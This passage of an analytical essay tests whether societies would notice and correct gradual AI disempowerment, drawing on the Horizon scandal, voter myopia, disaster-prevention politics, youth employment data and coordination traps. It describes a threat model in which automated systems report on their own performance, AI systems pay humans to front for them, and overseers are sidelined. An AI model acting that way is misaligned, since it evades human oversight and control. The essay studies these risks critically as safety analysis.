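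| Horizon | From September 1999 | Almost at once | December 2019 in court, but some Fujitsu staff knew before the rollout | Post Office prosecutions ended in 2013; courts quashed many convictions in 2021; compensation continues |
| Midlife deaths | Late 1990s | Their own illness or loss, but not the trend | Pattern widely known from 2015; causes still disputed | No clear correction |
| Leaded petrol | 1920s | Not at ordinary doses | Mostly from the 1970s | Gradually, from the 1970s to 2021 |

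Patients, Flint residents and postmasters all noticed the problems quickly, but official acceptance took about a year and a half in Flint, five years in Mid Staffordshire and twenty years for Horizon. How soon people noticed therefore explains very little of the difference in these delays.

A better explanation is how easily outsiders could get their own evidence. In Flint, anyone could send tap water to a laboratory, and a doctor could analyze blood tests without the water department's help. Mid Staffordshire's patients could describe what had happened to them, and the mortality rates gave outsiders a separate reason to worry. But postmasters couldn't inspect Horizon. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence that would have cleared the postmasters, and it took a lawsuit to make enough of it public.

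Three cases can't establish a rule, and they differ in other ways. Lead in children's blood alarms people more than a dispute about a shop's accounts, and officials may find it easier to believe a pediatrician than a defendant accused of theft. But if the pattern is real, it weakens the objection to the whimper story, because in that story automated systems would produce most of the evidence about their own performance. Horizon is the closest of the five cases to this, though its faults were much simpler than anything Christiano imagined, since the software didn't deliberately hide them.

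Christiano thought the comfortable period might last only a year or so. If it did, even the fastest of these corrections would be too slow. Flint took longer than that to switch its water supply back, even though the old pipeline was still available.

### The cases missing from the list

These cases can't show how often people notice a problem and get it fixed, because problems that are fixed quickly rarely become well known. Governments commission inquiries when ordinary complaints have failed. If a hospital's patients complain about the food and get better food the next day, nobody writes a report about it. The sycophantic version of ChatGPT is unusual because its maker published a detailed account of a problem that lasted only days.

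The published cases also leave out harms that nobody has discovered. Suppose that in one country people fix 90 harms within weeks and take years to fix another 10. In a second country, people fix 10 harms within weeks, take years to fix another 10 and never discover the remaining 80. Inquiries in both countries would examine about ten slow cases and might reach the same conclusions. The detection objection would be mostly right about the first country and mostly wrong about the second, but we couldn't tell from the published cases which one we live in.

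The harm leaded petrol caused at ordinary doses went unrecognized for decades, and researchers discovered it only after they had ways to measure it. This gives some reason to think that other undiscovered harms exist, but we can't tell from this case how many there are. Researchers could try to find out by testing people at random or going back through old records, looking for harm where nobody is currently complaining.

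The British government is now doing a little of this. Besides the Horizon compensation schemes, it runs one for victims of an earlier accounting program called Capture, and that scheme has paid out more than £9 million. It has also announced an independent investigation into other software that branches used before Horizon. Horizon had reached every branch by early 2002, so any false shortfalls the investigator finds will have gone unrecognized for more than two decades.

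## What people do after they notice

Flint got clean water back because outsiders identified the corrosion and the city could reconnect to its old supply. The detection objection holds only if whole societies can also find the source of a decline and then do something about it.

### Voters who judge the last year

In a democracy, people who think their lives have got worse can vote the government out. They can do this without a theory of what went wrong, but they need to judge the government's whole term, and they seem to be bad at that.

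The economy in an election year influences American presidential elections far more than growth over the full term does. Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, asked voters how they judged a president's economic record. The voters said they gave all four years roughly equal weight, with slightly more for recent ones, apparently unaware that they were mostly judging the last year.

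Suppose incomes grow by 3 percent a year for three years under one president and stay flat in the fourth. Under another, they stay flat for three years and grow by 3 percent in the fourth. People end up 9.3 percent richer under the first president and 3 percent richer under the second, but a voter who looks only at the final year prefers the second.

The researchers ran more than two dozen studies to find out why. In experiments, they showed people graphs of the economy under an unnamed president. They concluded that voters want to know total growth, rarely hear it in the news, and use recent growth in its place without realizing it. When the researchers supplied the total, the emphasis on the last year disappeared.

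This is encouraging for the objector, because voters had sensible aims and needed only one extra number to correct their mistake. But nobody can feel total growth over four years, so the remedy is another statistic. Direct experience has a similar bias. *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth* (Lenz 2014) cites research in which patients remembered a colonoscopy as less painful if doctors added a period of mild pain at the end. A government could therefore hide much of a bad term by arranging a good final year.

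### Rewards for rescue

Preventing harm is often cheaper than repairing it, but voters can't see the disasters that were prevented. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government spent more on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share by about 0.77 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, won it no detectable increase in votes.

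Yet spending on preparedness was very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 percent increase, about $6.7 million, prevented about $49 million of damage in the next election cycle, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. When they included later years, discounting for interest and wear, the estimate rose to about $15 per dollar. These are averages over past projects, and further projects might do less good. In the three years before the 2004 election, the government spent $68.18 per person on relief and $3.55 on preparedness.

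Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but gave no detectable credit for collective relief such as clearing debris. They also ignored preparedness projects, even large ones and those that began and ended within one presidential term, so neither project size nor confusion about which president deserved the credit seems to explain why preparedness went unrewarded. An automated government trained to win votes could learn from such data to neglect levees and send checks quickly after floods.

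Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their national surveys, large majorities wanted more spending on prevention, preferred prevention to relief, and favored hypothetical candidates who pursued it. Many people mentioned prevention before the interviewers did. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures.

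These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, because voters may want prevention but not hear who has provided it. Gilens and colleagues think this lack of information could explain why voters don't reward prevention. They cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief, which would give officials little reason to publicize prevention. If they are right, better reporting would help, but until voters get it, politicians have no more incentive to provide prevention than if voters didn't care about it.

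Living through disasters doesn't seem to make people more willing to prepare for them. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a survey of more than 2,500 Americans in which people with medium or high exposure to disasters were no more willing to support preparedness than people with little exposure. Someone whose house has flooded noticed the flood, but may not connect it with the failure to build a levee ten years earlier.

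*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* extends this argument to AI. If AI systems select information to hold people's attention, visible crises could take money and experts away from slower problems. The paper proposes prevention budgets that governments couldn't divert during a crisis. But Healy and Malhotra's figures show that the neglect of prevention can begin without AI.

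### Blaming the president for sharks

Voters may also punish a government for something it didn't cause. In *Blind Retrospection*, Achen and Bartels argue that voters regularly do this after droughts, floods and shark attacks. In their best-known example, sharks killed four people in New Jersey in the summer of 1916. That November, President Woodrow Wilson's vote in the four affected shore counties was about 3 percentage points lower than expected from their earlier voting.

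In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2017), Fowler and Hall checked this against all 97 recorded fatal attacks in the United States from 1872 to 2012. In their main estimate, an attack lowered the vote share of the president's party by half a percentage point in the county where it happened, an effect they couldn't distinguish from zero.

They also compared coastal with inland counties in nearly 600 state elections without shark attacks. A sound method would rarely have found an effect in these elections, but this one found an effect at least as large as New Jersey's in 32 percent of them and a statistically significant effect in 27 percent.

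In their reply, *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, Achen and Bartels (2018) say they never claimed that shark attacks generally affect elections. The 1916 attacks left shore resorts with 75 percent of their rooms vacant in high season, and people explicitly blamed Wilson for not solving the problem. They add that coastal and inland counties differ politically, so their votes often diverge for other reasons.

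That last point helps Fowler and Hall at least as much. If the coastal vote often moves by 3 points without shark attacks, a 3-point movement in one election is weak evidence that sharks caused it. *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026) studies the case again. Achen and Bartels have broader evidence from droughts and wet spells throughout the twentieth century, which Fowler and Hall didn't address. The effects varied widely, but voters usually punished the president's party.

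In their reply, Achen and Bartels argue that people's pain is unlikely to affect an election unless politicians or organized groups turn it into a political problem. They describe two historical cases in which nobody explicitly blamed the government, and voters didn't punish it. So even when millions of people feel a harm, someone may have to tell them whom to blame. If that person picked the wrong target, the result would be the badly directed reform that Christiano predicts.

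### Punishment without a diagnosis

An objector can reply that voters don't need to find the cause, because officials have a strong reason to find it if they lose their jobs whenever lives get worse. Similarly, a patient can change doctors until one makes her better, without learning any medicine.

Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014), in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*, give this reply a mathematical form. In their model, a voter wants a policy of 0. Moderate politicians always choose 0, while an extremist in office would like to choose *θ*. If the policy is *a*, the voter's welfare is

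−*a*² + *ε*,

where *ε* is luck. The voter might observe only her welfare, or she might observe the policy as well. She then chooses between the incumbent and a challenger, who may be a moderate or an extremist from the other side.

A voter who observes only her own welfare can't tell a bad policy from bad luck. But an extremist politician still has a reason to compromise, because a policy closer to 0, the moderate's policy, makes a good result more likely. If the voter can see the policy, partial compromise is useless, since any policy other than 0 reveals the extremist. The extremist must then either choose 0 or do what she wants and lose the election.

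Let *p* be the probability that a politician is moderate, and *δ* the weight everyone puts on the next term, with 1 − *δ* on this one. Imitating a moderate costs the extremist (1 − *δ*)*θ*² now. Losing office costs her *δ*(4 − 3*p*)*θ*² on average, because the challenger will choose either 0 or −*θ*. She therefore imitates a moderate when

*δ* ≥ 1/(5 − 3*p*).

If half of politicians are moderate and *θ* is 1, she does so when *δ* is at least 0.29. Solving the model for one value on each side of that threshold gives these results:

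| Weight on the next term | What the voter sees | Extremist's policy in the first term | Voter's average loss over both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Only her own welfare | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | Her welfare and the policy | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | Only her own welfare | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | Her welfare and the policy | 0 | 0.25 |

With the lower weight on the future, the voter does better when she knows only how her own life is going, but with the higher weight she does better if she can also see the policy. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita argue that evidence about voters alone can't show how well a democracy works, because politicians adjust to whatever voters can observe. They don't conclude that voters should be ignorant.

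This is a good answer to the claim that the shark attacks alone show that elections fail. It helps less against the whimper story, because the politician in the model knows exactly which policy would make the voter better off. The officials in Christiano's story depend on systems they don't understand, so voters could replace one government after another without getting closer to fixing the problem.

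The model also lets the voter feel the effects of a policy before she votes. If a policy improves her life this year and reduces her influence in twenty years, she will reelect the politician who chose it. An election also threatens only the people in office, so the companies running the automated systems may stay in place whoever wins.

### Why young people can't find work

People are already arguing about whether AI has reduced employment among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. After adjusting for changes at individual firms, it reported a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In an August 2026 update,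 the economists still reported a gap for young workers.

Lambert and Schindler offer remote work as a competing explanation. The two explanations are hard to separate because the jobs AI can help with are often jobs people can do from home. An employer might stop hiring beginners because AI does their tasks, or because beginners are hard to train when their colleagues aren't in the office.

A 23-year-old who has applied for a hundred jobs knows that she is unemployed, but the rejection letters don't tell her which explanation is right. She may not be able to learn it from her friends either, since they are probably applying for similar jobs. Researchers can make progress by comparing jobs where the two explanations predict different things:

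| Kind of job | If AI is the cause | If remote work is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to AI, done on site | Fewer young workers | Little change |
| Exposed to AI, done remotely | Fewer young workers | Fewer young workers |
| Not exposed to AI, done remotely | Little change | Fewer young workers |

Most office jobs belong in the middle row, where the explanations agree. The 2025 paper reported that its result held when it excluded occupations suited to remote work, which counts against remote work being the whole explanation. But both causes could contribute, and an occupation's suitability for remote work is only a rough guide to where a particular firm's employees work.

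Wu finds no spike in unemployment among graduates, but a real loss of jobs could be too small to show up in the unemployment rate. Suppose a fifth of new graduates would normally go into occupations exposed to AI, and a tenth of those jobs disappear. That affects 2 percent of graduates. If half of them find other work or go back to studying, graduate unemployment rises by only 1 percentage point, which an ordinary slowdown could easily cause. Wu's finding is better evidence against a collapse in graduate employment than against a shortage of jobs in particular occupations.

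Better data exist, but different companies hold them. Payroll companies know how many people of each age work in each job. Employers know where those people work, which AI tools they use and why managers stopped hiring. AI companies know which tasks their customers hand over. Ideally, an economist would combine all three for the same firms, starting from before the tools arrived. Some of these companies might prefer not to know the answer, and job applicants can't make them share their data.

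The dispute is a fairly easy test of the objection's third premise, because jobs are easy to count, the change is recent, and economists are looking for its cause. If they still disagree, people relying on their own experience have little chance of tracing a gradual loss of friendship or influence to its cause.

### Wanting everyone to leave

Even people who know the cause may be unable to act on it alone. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, asked American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and used real payments to give them a reason to answer honestly.

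| Platform | Average payment students needed to leave alone | Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $59 | $28 |
| Instagram | $47 | $10 |

Students wanted to use the platforms as long as their friends were there, but they would have preferred a month in which nobody, including themselves, used them. An economist who saw only the first column would miss that preference and conclude that students valued the platforms highly.

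If a typical student's preferences match the TikTok averages, and her score is 0 when nobody uses the platform, then her score is −28 when everyone uses it and −87 when everyone except her does. She keeps using TikTok because leaving by herself would lower her score by another 59, and each of her friends has the same reason to stay.

A company that measured how much people use its platform would see no sign of this. Making each student more aware of her own feelings wouldn't help either, since she already knows she would rather the platform didn't exist. The experiment covers only students and two platforms, and a month's absence is much easier to agree to than a permanent one. Still, it is unusually direct evidence against the objection's fourth premise, because the students could name both the problem and the solution.

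A law can sometimes solve a problem that people can't solve individually. In December 2025, Australia began requiring large social media platforms to keep out children under 16. If the platforms comply, a parent no longer has to choose between letting her son use them and making him the only one in his class who doesn't. But the law will work only if enough children leave at the same time, and they have good reason to lie about their age.

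### A state that slows down alone

A state that wants to slow automation has a similar problem. Suppose two states have equal economies. One restricts AI and grows by 3 percent a year, while the other doesn't and grows by 5 percent. After 20 years, the first state's economy has grown by 81 percent but is only 68 percent as large as the other's.

If a state slows down alone, its people don't become poorer, so those who care only about their own standard of living may accept slower growth to stay in control. But if the rival can use its lead against them, for example by building a stronger army or attracting their best companies, they could, like the students, be worse off slowing down alone than keeping up, even if both states would prefer to slow down together.

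In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this makes most proposed remedies inadequate. He asks what people would do if the measurements Kulveit and colleagues propose did reveal a problem. Rules requiring humans to approve important decisions would be expensive and would give countries without them an advantage. AI systems could also pay people to front for them. The human supervisors might know that they didn't understand the decisions and would probably be replaced if they argued or slowed things down.

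He also thinks that stopping the use of AI would require more coordination than stopping its development, since firms, states and individuals would all have reasons to use systems that already existed. Kulveit and colleagues add that pressure in one institution spreads to others, so a government couldn't protect itself from competition just by passing a good law. Nobody has yet observed such a situation, and frightened governments may do more than these arguments imply.

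States have escaped a trap like this before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that didn't join, which made staying out expensive. But only a few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes became available, and no country's military depended on producing them faster than its rivals. The public also learned of the damage from scientists' measurements, not from direct experience.

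States have one advantage over the students because there are few of them. An agreement between the handful of states with the most advanced AI could cover most of the problem. But a university can check whether a student's account is active much more easily than one state can check what another is running in its data centers. A state that suspects its rivals of cheating has nearly as much reason to keep going as one that knows they are cheating.

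### Whether unease finds a target

Many people are already uneasy about AI. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults, half said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and 10 percent said they were more excited than concerned. Half also expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, while 5 percent expected it to make them better.

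These answers resemble the answers about national crime more than those about a burglary at home, which weakens the objector's case for treating them as an early warning. Pew asked what AI would do to people in general, and people have long tended to think that others are getting worse. The answers don't show whether anyone's friendships have suffered. They also give a legislator very little to act on, because "AI" could mean a chatbot, a hiring system or a picture in the news.

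Laws have been most specific where the harm was also specific. After parents said that chatbots had contributed to their children's suicides, California passed a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell people that they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise be misled. The parents could point to a particular child, product and conversation, and others could check their accounts against the transcripts. Correction happened much as the objector expects, although it came too late for those families.

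People who have slowly lost influence have no such transcript. Another California law, which took effect in January 2026, is closer to their problem. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. This could reveal dangers that the public would never notice. But it relies on the companies to recognize an incident and describe it accurately, and Horizon's victims spent years trying to get evidence from the organizations whose system was at fault.
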